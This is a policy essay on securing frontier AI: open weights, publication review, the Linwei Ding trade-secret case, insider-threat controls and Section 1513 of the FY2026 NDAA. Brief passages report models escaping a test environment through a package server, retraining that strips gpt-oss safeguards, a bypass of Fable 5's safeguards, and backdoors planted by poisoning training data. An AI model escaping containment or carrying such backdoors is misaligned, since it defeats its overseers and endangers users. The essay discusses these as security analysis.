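If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights, it could still have closed its own service on the evening of the order, but every downloaded copy would have kept running. It could have offered people running those copies the classifier it later built to block Amazon's technique, but the users it was worried about would have left the classifier off.

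Some customers want open weights for this reason. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) argues that a government with its own copy of a model controls it on its own terms, because no vendor can withdraw it. Grogan is right about control. The Pentagon would not have needed to argue with Anthropic about terms of use if it had run an open model on its own computers, and a Toronto law firm that lost access to Fable 5 in June could have kept using gpt-oss. His paper is polemical, however, and Epoch AI's figures contradict its claim that open models have reached the frontier.

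This permanence weakens OpenAI's argument about soft power. Countries that fly the F-35 depend on the United States for parts and upgrades, but a country that runs gpt-oss needs nothing more from OpenAI or the US government. Its programmers may get used to American tools and formats, which has some value to American companies, but the US government can't threaten to take the model away.

### From the transformer to the 722 manuscripts

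In 2017, eight researchers, most of them at Google, published *Attention Is All You Need*. The paper introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's leading language models, including those built by Google's competitors. The "T" in GPT stands for "transformer", and the gpt-oss model card lists the paper as its first reference.

Companies soon began to withhold more. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2 but released only a small version, because it feared that people would use the full model to produce deceptive text. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November. In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI left out the model's size, architecture, hardware, training data and training method, citing both competition and safety.

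In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Papers on generative AI that the company considered strategic had to wait six months before publication, and authors needed more approvals. The newspaper relied on current and former researchers, one of whom said they could not imagine the company releasing the transformer paper now.

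The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academic researchers compile, scores AI developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about their data, computing, models and users. The average rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to about 40 in the December 2025 edition. The researchers revised the questions and added companies between the last two editions, so those averages are not strictly comparable. Meta and DeepSeek, which had both released the weights of leading models, scored below the average because they disclosed little about how they made those models.

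In 2026, companies continued to publish some of their work and withhold the rest. Grogan writes that by early 2026, most of the leading open reasoning models came from China. Meta released an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, in August, according to Hindustan Times. On October 6, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released, The Next Web reported. Many include proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step, and OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors.

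Mathematicians can check the results in the manuscripts without access to the model, whereas users of gpt-oss have the model but don't know what OpenAI trained it on. OpenAI kept the details of its training methods secret in both cases. It evidently thought the publicity from the manuscripts justified showing foreign intelligence services that it has a model worth stealing, which is the kind of hint that the Pentagon's review of contractors' publications is supposed to catch.

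### Reviewing weights before release

Review before publication makes the most sense for model weights. A company releases them only a few times a year, outsiders can test them in advance, and a mistaken release can't be undone. Ten business days would be far too short, though, because an outside team needs weeks to retrain a model for misuse and test the result. The team also needs the authority to block the release.

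A company could also sell access to a model for several months before it publishes the weights. It would then see how people try to misuse the model, and could still cancel the release. OpenAI published gpt-oss without first offering it through its own API. The delay would do most companies little harm, because their open models are usually weaker than the ones they sell.

The main drawback is that if American developers have to wait and Chinese developers don't, people who want open weights will use Chinese models in the meantime. That is a good reason to exempt weak models from lengthy review, but a poor one for publishing a model that could give novices real help in making a biological weapon, since a Chinese company might decide not to publish an equivalent one.

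### Training methods and the case for secrecy

Algorithmic secrets are easy to carry. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that they need protection even sooner than weights do, because researchers are inventing the methods for future models now. He estimates that keeping these methods secret could give American companies an advantage equivalent to having 10 to 100 times as much computing power. He extrapolated this figure from past progress, and it assumes that American companies would be years ahead if their methods didn't leak.

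He takes his precedent from nuclear physics. In 1939, the physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues to stop publishing on fission so that Germany would not learn from them, and Niels Bohr replied that secrecy must never enter physics. In 1940, Enrico Fermi's measurements suggested that graphite would work in a reactor, and Szilard persuaded him not to publish them. German physicists had measured impure graphite, and their program relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much Fermi's silence contributed to that choice, but it is one of the best examples of an unpublished result that may have held back a rival.

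Only a few people knew Fermi's result, and the war gave them a strong reason to keep quiet. At an AI company, hundreds of people may know how a new training method works, and they talk to friends at other companies and change jobs. Withholding the paper prevents the method from spreading through publication, but employees can still pass it on, so the company also needs controls on insiders.

Secrecy also does more harm when a field builds on shared work. The architecture of gpt-oss combines published ideas from many places, including a way of tracking word order that came from researchers at a Chinese company. DeepSeek has described its methods for cheap training in public reports, and Grogan notes that several of those methods came from American research. A company that stops publishing can still read everyone else's papers, so each company benefits from keeping its own work secret. But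 as more companies do this, all of them have less published research to build on.

Companies are under pressure to publish because the researchers they want to hire build their reputations on papers. The Financial Times reported that DeepMind's publication restrictions had contributed to some departures. For an important method, a six-month delay before publication is a reasonable compromise. If open-weight models follow the best closed ones by about four months, competitors will often have found an equivalent method by the time the paper appears, and the researchers will still get credit for their work.

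A government official would be a poor judge of such papers, because the most valuable detail might be one setting in an appendix that only people who train similar models would recognize. The company's own researchers can do the review, and they have a strong incentive to do it carefully because it mostly protects the company's commercial lead. They should concentrate on the few methods that matter and let the rest be published. Otherwise, a company that produces hundreds of papers will create a queue that the Pentagon, with its eight requests a week, has never had to deal with.

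### Safety and security findings

Companies have the least reason to hold back what they learn about safety and security, because their competitors' mistakes can hurt everyone. When OpenAI explained how its models had used a package server to escape their test environment, other developers could check their own servers for the same weakness.

Some findings should be published only after a delay. In ordinary software, a researcher who discovers a flaw usually tells the maker privately and waits, often 90 days, before publishing. This also works for a bypass like the one Amazon found in Fable 5, because the developer can fix its service in the meantime. Waiting would not have the same effect for gpt-oss, because no fix would reach every copy.

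A researcher can also publish a finding without publishing instructions. Wallace and colleagues described in general terms how they had retrained gpt-oss for misuse, but withheld the resulting weights and the detailed procedure. Their paper showed how dangerous the model could become but gave attackers little new information, since earlier papers had already shown that retraining removes safeguards.

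Open weights let outsiders produce findings that a company might miss or prefer not to look for. Outsiders can retrain gpt-oss, examine its internal workings and repeat one another's experiments on the same model, without asking OpenAI. OpenAI avoided directly training the models' reasoning traces to look good, so that researchers could study whether the traces reveal misbehavior. It also offered $500,000 in prizes for finding new safety problems in the models. Much of this work would be impossible through an API, where the company hides the traces and can change the model at any time.

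Reviewers of safety papers may suppress embarrassing ones. According to the Financial Times, DeepMind blocked research showing that Google's Gemini model was less capable or less safe than competing models. The people responsible for a product should therefore not make the final decision on a paper that criticizes it. The Pentagon's 10 business days would be a sensible deadline for this review, provided researchers could publish if nobody had raised a specific security objection by then.

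## The Google trade-secret theft and controls on insiders

A company that stops publishing its methods still has to trust the employees who know them. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than a thousand confidential files to a personal account over about a year. Google discovered the copying only after he had founded his own AI company in China. Because the case went to trial, outsiders know far more about it than about most insider thefts. Defense contractors have rules about nearly everything Ding did, including his outside jobs, his long trip abroad and the documents he could open.

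### What Ding took

Ding joined Google in May 2019 and wrote software that helped graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips most AI companies use, run efficiently in Google's data centers. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account from May 21, 2022, to May 2, 2023. He copied text from internal documents into the Notes app on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDF files, and uploaded those. Prosecutors said this helped him avoid immediate detection, presumably because the PDFs no longer looked like copies of Google's files.

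Prosecutors counted 1,255 documents totaling about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. They treated 105 of them as trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Many news reports cite 2,000 pages, which probably covers only the pages with trade secrets.

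The documents describe how Google builds and runs the supercomputers that train its models. They cover Google's own AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), its GPU machines, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. They don't include model weights, so nobody could use them to run Google's Gemini model. Like the C-17 manuals that Su Bin's partners took, they would save a competitor years of design work, but not the work of building the machines.

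### How Google found out

Less than a month after the first upload, the head of Rongshu, a startup in Beijing, offered Ding the job of chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. Ding was in China from October 29, 2022 to March 25, 2023, and met investors on Rongshu's behalf. By the end of May 2023, he had founded Zhisuan, which planned to make software to manage large groups of AI chips. That November he presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing, and a company document he circulated said "we just need to replicate and upgrade" Google's platform. He did not tell Google about either company.

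Google had rules and tools that should have made the theft difficult. Ding's employment agreement banned outside work that competed with Google. The company logged file transfers, automatically limited network access for employees traveling to China, and had an alert for anyone whose badge and login appeared in different places.

Google first caught him on December 2, 2023, when he uploaded more files from China to a second personal account. On December 8, he told an investigator he only wanted a record of his own work and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. That same week, a colleague scanned his badge three times at Google's offices to make it look as if he was there. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. He resigned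 on December 26, so he must have downloaded them after signing the statement.

He had also booked a one-way flight to Beijing for January 7. On December 29, Google learned about his presentation to investors, cut off his access and searched his past activity. It found the year of uploads only then, although the first had been in its logs for 19 months. The FBI searched his home the day before his flight.

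Most of these details come from the indictment, and the jury didn't have to confirm each of them to convict him.

### The verdict and the sentence

On January 29, 2026, the jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief knew or intended that the theft would benefit a foreign government. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions for lack of that proof and let the trade-secret convictions stand (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Ding had applied to a Chinese government talent program and planned to work with state bodies, but the evidence for this dated from months after he took the files.

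On September 1, Judge Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison and two years of supervised release. Chhabria considered the standard range of zero to six months too low, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The Justice Department is appealing to reinstate the espionage counts, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

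In October, the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, on the startup program MiraclePlus, and on three related companies. The indictment alleges that Ding gave a MiraclePlus affiliate seven percent of Zhisuan in return for capital. MiraclePlus denies that it invested, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*.

In July, Gekker and colleagues cited the case as a theft for China's benefit, but the August ruling removed the legal finding that supported that description. The ruling matters less for security, because Google lost the same documents whether Ding meant to help China or enrich himself.

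### Which defense practices would have helped

| What Google missed or allowed | Defense practice that addresses it | Would it probably have mattered? |
|---|---|---|
| A year of uploads to a personal account | Insider-threat program | Yes, more than anything else |
| A GPU engineer with TPU design documents | Need-to-know | Yes, he would have taken less |
| Five months in China | Reports of foreign travel | Perhaps, by prompting questions |
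| Jobs at two Chinese companies | Reports of foreign business and outside work | Only if someone checked |
| Changes in his life after Google hired him | Continuous vetting | Perhaps, through travel records |
| A colleague scanning his badge | Entry with a badge plus a code or fingerprint | Little, since he had already taken most of the files |
| One person copying files alone | Two-person rule | No |

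The insider-threat program that the NISP requires would have helped most because it combines scattered facts. A contractor must gather information from its personnel, security and computer departments, monitor what people do on classified computers, report anything that suggests an insider threat, and train employees to recognize the signs. Google had logs of Ding's uploads and could see where he logged in from. Each fact alone might have had an innocent explanation, but a long stay in China combined with hundreds of uploads to a personal account should have led someone to ask questions in 2022.

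Google made its worst mistake after December 2, when it had caught him once but accepted his signature instead of searching his earlier activity. The December 29 search found the uploads quickly, so an earlier search would probably have found them too. It would not have undone the copying, but Google could have cut off his access before he put the files on his own computer.

A contractor might also have missed the uploads, because the NISP's monitoring rule applies to classified systems, and documents like Ding's might have been on the contractor's ordinary business network. NIST SP 800-171, which covers that network, requires activity logs and training on insider threats, but the logs would reveal the uploads only if someone reviewed them.

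Need-to-know rules would have limited the damage. Ding's lawyers said more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of the documents he copied, while prosecutors said Google restricted the trade secrets to people whose jobs related to them. Even on the prosecutors' account, the restrictions look loose, because at least three of the seven categories of stolen secrets concerned TPUs, including the chip's internal specifications, and Ding mainly worked on software for GPUs.

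Reporting rules depend on employees being honest, and Ding was not. People with clearances must report foreign travel, usually in advance, and those with Top Secret clearances must also report direct involvement in a foreign business. Google already required employees to report remote work from abroad. People take such a rule more seriously when they could lose their clearance, and with it their job, for breaking it. Still, Google could have learned more by checking login locations than by relying on Ding to report.

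Continuous vetting would have been of limited help. The government's automated checks cover American criminal and financial records, which would not show a salary or a company in China. The checks can also include foreign travel, so they might have flagged the five-month trip.

A two-person rule requires a second authorized person to be present or to approve an action. It makes sense for launching a missile or copying a model's weights, but engineers open technical documents all day, and nobody could approve each access.

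A rule based on nationality might not have covered Ding either. He became a US permanent resident in 2021, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, so neither the deemed-export rule nor an order like the one on Fable 5 would have applied to him when he took the files. A citizens-only clearance rule would have excluded him, but it would also have excluded many colleagues who stole nothing.

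### Insiders at defense companies

Defense companies have also lost secrets to their own employees. The engineer Chenguang Gong took more than 3,600 files, including technology for detecting missile launches, and was sentenced to nearly four years in prison. He had traveled to China to seek money from government talent programs and admitted in a 2019 email that he "took a risk" because he worked for an American military company, according to the US Department of Justice. According to National Law Review's *What Every Multinational Should Know About … The First Use of Economic Sanctions*, Peter Williams, a former general manager at a US defense contractor, sold a Russian broker hacking tools that were reportedly meant only for the US and allied governments.

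People with security clearances have done worse. Edward Snowden was a cleared contractor when he copied a huge collection of National Security Agency documents in 2013. Harold Martin, another contractor, took classified material home for about 20 years before the FBI arrested him in 2016. Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guardsman with a Top Secret clearance, posted secret documents in an online chat group. His superiors had warned him at least twice in autumn 2022 about his handling of intelligence, but he kept his access until 2023.

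In both Teixeira's case and Ding's, the organization caught the man doing something suspicious and let him carry on. A clearance investigation mainly covers a person's past, so it can miss someone who changes later. Google hired Ding in 2019, three years before his first known theft, and even an excellent background check then might have found nothing.

These failures don't prove that clearances are useless. Roughly four million Americans hold one, few of them leak, and nobody can count the people the process rejected or deterred. But the government decided that clearances weren't enough. After Chelsea Manning, an Army analyst with a clearance, gave hundreds of thousands of files to WikiLeaks in 2010, President Obama ordered agencies to set up insider-threat programs. The Pentagon extended the requirement to contractors in 2016.

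### A private replacement for clearances

The private vetting system in the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, with stricter requirements at each successive level. An employee's level depends on their access to the protected models and to critical infrastructure.

| | Lowest levels | Highest levels |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting | Baseline checks | Interviews with the employee and with references, whose identities the company verifies |
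| Monitoring | Periodic checks | Intensive monitoring of work on compartmented systems |
| Obligations | An ordinary confidentiality agreement | Special rules for people who look after the models, and restrictions after they leave |

Only people at SenL-5 may enter the secure rooms without an escort. Two people must approve critical operations on protected models. The detailed definitions are in a separate framework document.

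As an engineer working on data-center software, Ding would presumably have ranked above the lowest level. But the standard's isolated network would have done more than its vetting to stop him, because he could not have uploaded a PDF to a personal account from a computer with no outside connection. He would have had to smuggle the files out or memorize them, and memorizing 14,000 pages would have been impractical.

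The task force describes its levels as the strongest private approximation of clearances that is feasible, and it lists as an open question whether private vetting can be good enough. There are several things a private employer can't do, or can't do on its own authority:

- It can't search intelligence files or border records for an applicant's foreign ties.
- It can't use the criminal law to make applicants tell the truth, whereas lying on the government's clearance questionnaire is a federal crime.
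- In most cases, it can't use a polygraph to screen staff, because federal law forbids it.
- It generally can't reject permanent residents for not being citizens, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires citizenship.
- If it is in California, as most leading American AI companies are, it can't stop a former employee from joining a competitor, because the state does not enforce such agreements.

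The last limit is a problem for SenL-5. A company can forbid a departing researcher to disclose its methods, but it can't keep the researcher from using the same knowledge and skill at a rival. It also can't impose the prison sentences that leakers of classified information face, such as the 15 years Teixeira got. Private secrets do have some criminal protection, since Ding could in principle have received ten years for each count of trade-secret theft. But a sentence of less than a year is a weak deterrent to someone who hopes to found a billion-dollar company.

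### Clearances or tailored checks

Gekker and colleagues suggested that the government either extend clearances to AI researchers in sensitive roles or run tailored checks without granting a clearance.

Security clearances would give a company the government's full background investigation of its employees and continuing checks on them. Cleared employees could also receive classified warnings about who is trying to steal from the company, and sharing such intelligence is another of the paper's priorities. But the citizenship requirement would exclude many of the researchers, and an engineer who trains a commercial model may never need to see classified information. A company's security chief does need the warnings, so clearances suit a small security team better than a research department.

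Tailored checks could include foreign researchers and would probably be faster. But they would be least reliable for the people companies worry about most, because American records contain little about someone who grew up in China. Companies would also have to keep checking employees after hiring them. A check in 2019 would have come before any of Ding's known wrongdoing, but a repeat in 2023 might at least have revealed his five months abroad.

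Under either option, people need a way to challenge a bad result. A contractor's employee who is about to lose a clearance can see the reasons, as far as secrecy allows, and ask for a hearing. A researcher who fails an informal check might not get the job and never learn why. Chinese researchers would have reason to worry about this. In April 2025, Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have charged Ding if another country had been involved, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. He still sentenced Ding above the standard range later.

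Tailored checks are the better starting point for most staff. Companies would need a new law or government program to get access to the results, but the checks don't require treating commercial AI research as classified.

### Whether compartments slow research too much

Thiergart's main objection to military need-to-know rules was that they would make AI research too slow. The usual reply is that very few people need the weights themselves. Most researchers and engineers need the model's answers, which they can get through an internal interface without being able to copy the weights.

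The reply is mostly right about weights. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* lists training and fine-tuning models, running them, and studying their internal workings as the work that needs direct access to weights. Even for this work, a researcher can often submit a job to a protected system and receive the results without handling the file. This arrangement would hinder interpretability researchers, who study a model's internal numbers, the most because they often don't know in advance what they will want to look at, and so it would also hinder some safety work.

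The reply doesn't work for methods and designs, which are what Ding took. To make a model train faster, engineers have to know how the chips, the network and the training software work together, and a good idea may come from someone on another team. Hiding the weights from these engineers would hardly affect their work, but it could suffer a lot if they couldn't see what their colleagues were doing.

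The leaders of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, faced the same choice. General Leslie Groves wanted each scientist to know only what the job required. At the Los Alamos laboratory, Robert Oppenheimer insisted on regular meetings where scientists from different groups could discuss the whole project, because he thought they would solve problems faster. The laboratory finished its work in just over two years, but one of its cleared scientists, Klaus Fuchs, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Oppenheimer's policy probably helped both the project and Fuchs, though historians can't measure either effect.

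An AI company can avoid the worst of this tradeoff by restricting documents by subject. Ding may have needed to know how Google's GPU software worked with the rest of the data center, but it is less clear why he needed the TPU's instruction set. Google could have denied him that file without stopping any useful conversation. Engineers who need something outside their area could request it, which would leave a record for the insider-threat team. Managers would need to be able to approve requests within hours, because people would start sharing copies informally if approval took days.

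### Compartments at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI has already tried compartmentalizing its methods. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that the company had begun "information tenting" the previous summer. While OpenAI was developing its o1 reasoning model, staff had to check that a colleague was in the project's "tent" before discussing the model in shared office space. One person told the newspaper that employees at first had access to everything or nothing, and that the company later gave them access to only the parts they needed. OpenAI also put much of its technology on isolated systems and required fingerprint scans to enter some rooms.

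OpenAI released the first version of o1 that September, and it became one of the company's most important advances. So ambitious AI research is possible with compartments, although o1 might have arrived sooner without them. The report relied on people familiar with the changes, and OpenAI has published no figures on delays.

Strict secrecy can also make it harder for employees to raise concerns. OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in 2024 for allegedly leaking information. He said the document contained ideas about safety that he had shared with outside researchers for feedback, and that he had earlier angered managers by sending the board a memo about weak security. OpenAI disputed parts of his account. Whoever is right, a company that investigates leaks needs a channel for safety complaints that the investigators don't control.

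Anthropic has concentrated on protecting its model weights. In May 2025, it said that access to them required authorization from two people, so one dishonest employee could not copy them by the normal route. Its safety policy at the time did not promise protection against sophisticated insiders, and its scope excluded employees who already had access to systems that process the weights. That is a large exception, because those employees are best placed to steal a model.

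Contractors need the same controls as employees. One of the people who got into Anthropic's Mythos model in April 2026 had access through contract work. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published how many people can reach its weights, so outsiders can't tell how small that group is.

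## Section 1513 and the extension of contractor security rules to AI

In December 2025, Congress ordered the Pentagon to write security rules for the AI it buys and to put them into its contracts. The order is Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2026, the yearly law that sets defense policy. This section comes closer than any other American law to treating AI developers as defense contractors. But the rules will apply only to companies that sell to the Pentagon, which provides a small share of AI companies' revenue.

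### What Section 1513 requires

Section 1513 of the FY2026 NDAA requires the defense secretary to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for "covered" AI. The secretary must then amend DFARS, or take similar action, to make contractors follow the framework. The full text is in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, 2025).

Covered AI means a system that the Pentagon has acquired, plus every component involved in developing and deploying it. The definition lists source code, model weights, training data, the software used to test the system, and "details of any methods and algorithms" behind it. It therefore includes algorithmic secrets, which RAND left out of its 2024 study.

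The framework must cover theft, tampering, data poisoning, counterfeit parts, continuous monitoring and incident reporting. It must also cover insider threats, but only those from the Pentagon's own workforce, not the developer's. A rule that applied to a developer's employee like Linwei Ding would have to be based on the more general language on theft.

The secretary must draw as far as feasible on NIST's 800 series, which includes SP 800-171 for contractors' networks and SP 800-53 for federal systems. He must also build the framework as an extension of existing programs such as CMMC, which protects only two kinds of information. The Pentagon defines the first as nonpublic information that the government provides, or that a contractor generates for it, under a contract. The second is controlled unclassified information, which the government owns or a company holds on its behalf. A C-17 manual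 fits these definitions, but the weights of a model that OpenAI trained for its own business do not. To cover such weights, the Pentagon would have to expand the kinds of information CMMC protects as well as change its security requirements.

The framework must give priority to the most capable AI systems. Its strictest requirements must provide protection "similar to the protection offered by national security systems." Federal law uses the term "national security systems" for government computers that handle classified files, intelligence work, military command or weapons. Some of these systems are unclassified and others hold Top Secret files, so the required protection could range from that of a well-run military network to something near SL5.

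The rules must also depend on whether a company develops, deploys, stores or hosts the AI. Some difference is reasonable, since a cloud provider that guards a finished file has a different job from a developer with hundreds of researchers. But every company that hosts a model has a complete copy of the weights, so if the rules for hosts were much lighter than those for developers, thieves would target the hosts.

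Finally, the secretary has to weigh the harm of slowing AI development against the security benefits. Companies can use this clause to oppose any measure that takes up researchers' time, but it doesn't necessarily favor weak rules, because the secretary must also consider US technological leadership, which the theft of a leading model would damage.

### One model, two customers

Suppose a company trains a base model and makes two versions of it. The consumer version runs in 20 data centers around the world. The government version runs in one American data center and serves the Pentagon. The company also has a stronger model that it uses for its own research and has never sold to the Pentagon.

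| What the company has | Does Section 1513 reach it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The government version and its data center | Yes | The Pentagon acquired this system |
| The base model's weights | Probably | The company made the government version from them |
| The training data and methods | Yes | The definition lists both |
| The consumer version's weights | Unclear | The Pentagon didn't acquire this version, but it is almost the same model |
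| Data centers that run only the consumer version | Probably not | They play no part in the government's system |
| Researchers who know the methods | Indirectly | The text includes the methods but has no vetting rule for company staff |
| The stronger model | No, unless it helped make the government version | The Pentagon never acquired it |

The consumer version is the hardest case because it comes from the same base model as the Pentagon's version, and the extra training that separates them usually leaves most of the model's abilities intact. The Pentagon's lawyers could argue that guarding one version is pointless while a near-copy is stored in 20 other buildings. The company's lawyers would answer that Congress wanted rules "narrowly tailored" to the specific technology the Pentagon acquired. The company's reading will probably prevail in practice. Under the broader reading, one Pentagon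 contract would subject a worldwide consumer business to military security, and a company would drop the contract rather than accept that.

The effect on staff depends largely on which NIST requirements the Pentagon chooses. SP 800-171 requires companies to screen people before giving them access to protected systems, but it doesn't specify how thorough the screening must be. The rules for national security systems could be much more demanding.

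Section 1513 doesn't cover a company's stronger model if the Pentagon has acquired only a weaker one, even though a spy would want the stronger model most. The section requires that the most capable systems get priority, but only among those the Pentagon has acquired. The stronger model might still be covered if the company used its answers to train the government version, as companies often do. Those answers would be development data, and the stronger model would arguably be a component.

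The strict top tier also gives companies a reason to sell the Pentagon older models. A company could supply last year's model under moderate rules and keep its newest one out of the framework. Military users would object, but the company would lose little revenue.

The definition of a covered company also has gaps. It includes any company with "a contract or other agreement" with the Pentagon for developing, deploying, storing or hosting covered AI. The words "other agreement" matter because the Pentagon buys a lot of new technology through flexible deals that are exempt from the normal purchasing rules. But if the Pentagon gets a model through a cloud provider or a software contractor, the developer's agreement is with that seller, and the developer might escape the rules altogether. DFARS 252.204-7012 avoids this problem by requiring contractors to put the same clause in their subcontracts.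 The Pentagon could try this for AI, although Section 1513 doesn't mention subcontractors.

It is also unclear whether the Pentagon "acquires" a system when it only pays for answers through an API. Congress included companies that host AI, which suggests it was thinking of services as well as delivered software.

The Pentagon could narrow the rules further by exempting commercial products. It proposed a similar exemption in May 2026, in a separate rule that would extend foreign-ownership reviews to unclassified contracts worth more than $5 million. Bradley Arant Boult Cummings' *Unclassified Defense Contractors* explains that commercial products and services would generally be exempt from that rule unless a senior official found a national security risk. Section 1513 contains no such exemption, but if the Pentagon added one, a frontier model sold on commercial terms could be exempt from rules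 that Congress wrote with frontier models in mind.

### A separate copy for the government

AI companies already have a way to serve the Pentagon without changing the rest of their business. They put a separate copy of the model on a cloud system that the government has accredited, usually in these steps:

1. A cloud provider such as Amazon or Microsoft sets up data centers for government customers, with separate networks and screened administrators.
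2. The Pentagon reviews the data centers and authorizes them for information up to a certain sensitivity. Its scale goes up to Impact Level 6, for secret information.
3. The developer supplies a copy of the weights, sometimes after extra training for government work.
4. Government employees use the model inside that network, so their questions and documents stay there.

This arrangement protects the customer's data, which is the purpose of the Pentagon's cloud rules. The developer can also keep its foreign researchers and worldwide customers, since neither group has access to the government's network.

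It protects the model much less, because a spy can still target the commercial copies, the company's training systems, or the researchers who know its methods.

Keeping a separate copy of a model in a government data center doesn't fully protect the Pentagon. If a spy plants a backdoor in the base model by poisoning its training data, the developer will deliver the backdoor along with the weights. The model will then be compromised even if the data center's guards, locks and encryption all work as intended. This is the best argument for the broad definition in Section 1513, because even a defense secretary who cared only about his own department's systems would need rules for the developer's training data and source code.

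A company could avoid the shared base model by training a second model from scratch for the government, but this could cost as much as training the first. The government would also have to pay again each time it wanted to match a newer commercial version.

The Pentagon could own more of the computers. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that the administration asked for $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure in fiscal 2027. The request was part of a $350 billion package that Republicans could pass without Democratic votes, but the House's budget plan allows for at most $60 billion of such defense spending. Government ownership would secure the place where the model runs, but it would protect training only if companies also trained their models on the government's machines.

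Congress has tried to keep the separate government copies more current. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), Section 1521 of the same law mandates timelines for the officials who authorize cloud services. That should help the Pentagon get new models sooner, and it makes a separate copy more attractive to both the Pentagon and the AI companies.

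### Where the rules stood in late 2026

Section 1513 gives no deadline for the framework or the contract rules, as Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) points out. The only fixed date was June 16, 2026, when the secretary's update to the congressional defense committees was due. The law doesn't require him to publish the update, so the lack of a public report doesn't mean he missed the date. A change to DFARS normally begins with a proposed rule that the public can comment on. Section 1513 imposes nothing on AI companies until the Pentagon changes DFARS or puts similar terms into its agreements.

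The AI rules could take years to take effect. CMMC began with a provision in the fiscal 2020 defense authorization act, and its first phase took effect in November 2025, almost six years later. At the same pace, the AI rules would take effect in late 2031.

The Pentagon also suspended the second phase of CMMC on July 13, according to the Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026). That phase would have been the most useful part of CMMC for AI. Most contractors assess themselves in the first phase, but the second, due on November 10, 2026, would have sent outside assessors to many companies that handle sensitive unclassified data. A companion memo told officials to remove requirements for outside and government assessments from new solicitations, the law blog Byte Back (2026) reported.

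Contractors still have to protect the data. The Department of War lists what remains:

- At Level 1, a company checks itself every year against 15 basic requirements.
- At Level 2, it checks itself every three years against the 110 requirements in NIST SP 800-171, and confirms each year that it still meets them.
- The government carries out some assessments of its own.
- DFARS 252.204-7012, with its duty to report cyber incidents, still applies.

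Self-assessments can be badly wrong. In 2021, the contractor MORSECORP gave itself a score of 104 out of 110 on the NIST requirements. The next year, a consultant it hired found that the real score was minus 142. The company paid $4.6 million in 2025 to settle the government's claims. The threat of such a penalty gives contractors a reason to be honest, but MORSECORP needed an outside consultant to find its error.

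The Pentagon's reason for the suspension was the cost to small businesses. At a House hearing on November 18, the head of a five-person company said he had been quoted just under $200,000 to prepare for and pass a Level 2 assessment, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*. That is a serious problem for a small machine shop, but OpenAI or Google could easily afford it. The Pentagon could spare small suppliers and still require outside inspections of companies with frontier models.

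The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, also wants CMMC to rely less on checks at a single point in time, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). That change would suit AI companies for the same reason continuous authorization would. Davies said in September that the department had received more than 1,100 responses about the program and over half supported the pause. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported in late October that the task force reviewing CMMC had outlined short- and medium-term steps. The pause was still in force at the November hearing.

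The small companies' other complaint would apply to AI too. They said officials and prime contractors mark so much information as sensitive, and so inconsistently, that suppliers secure whole packages of data to protect a few details. One manufacturer said engineering drawings "can't be neatly separated" into sensitive and harmless parts. With AI, the Pentagon would have to decide which of a company's thousands of experiments, datasets and scripts count as components of the model it bought. If it marked all of them, the company might have to secure most of its research department for one government contract.

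The administration's other main policy on frontier AI is voluntary. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, and the Federal Register published it three days later as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It directs officials to design a framework under which developers can choose to give the government access to certain frontier models for 30 days before deployment, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. Officials had until August 1 to design it, according to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026).

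Trump had postponed signing a broader version of the order in May because he disliked parts of it. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, reports that the final order requires no license, permit or advance clearance for new models. Officials can use the 30 days to find out what a model can do, but that doesn't by itself make the developer guard the weights any better. Ten days after the signing, the administration imposed the export order on Fable 5, which gave companies reason to doubt that cooperation under the executive order would stay voluntary.

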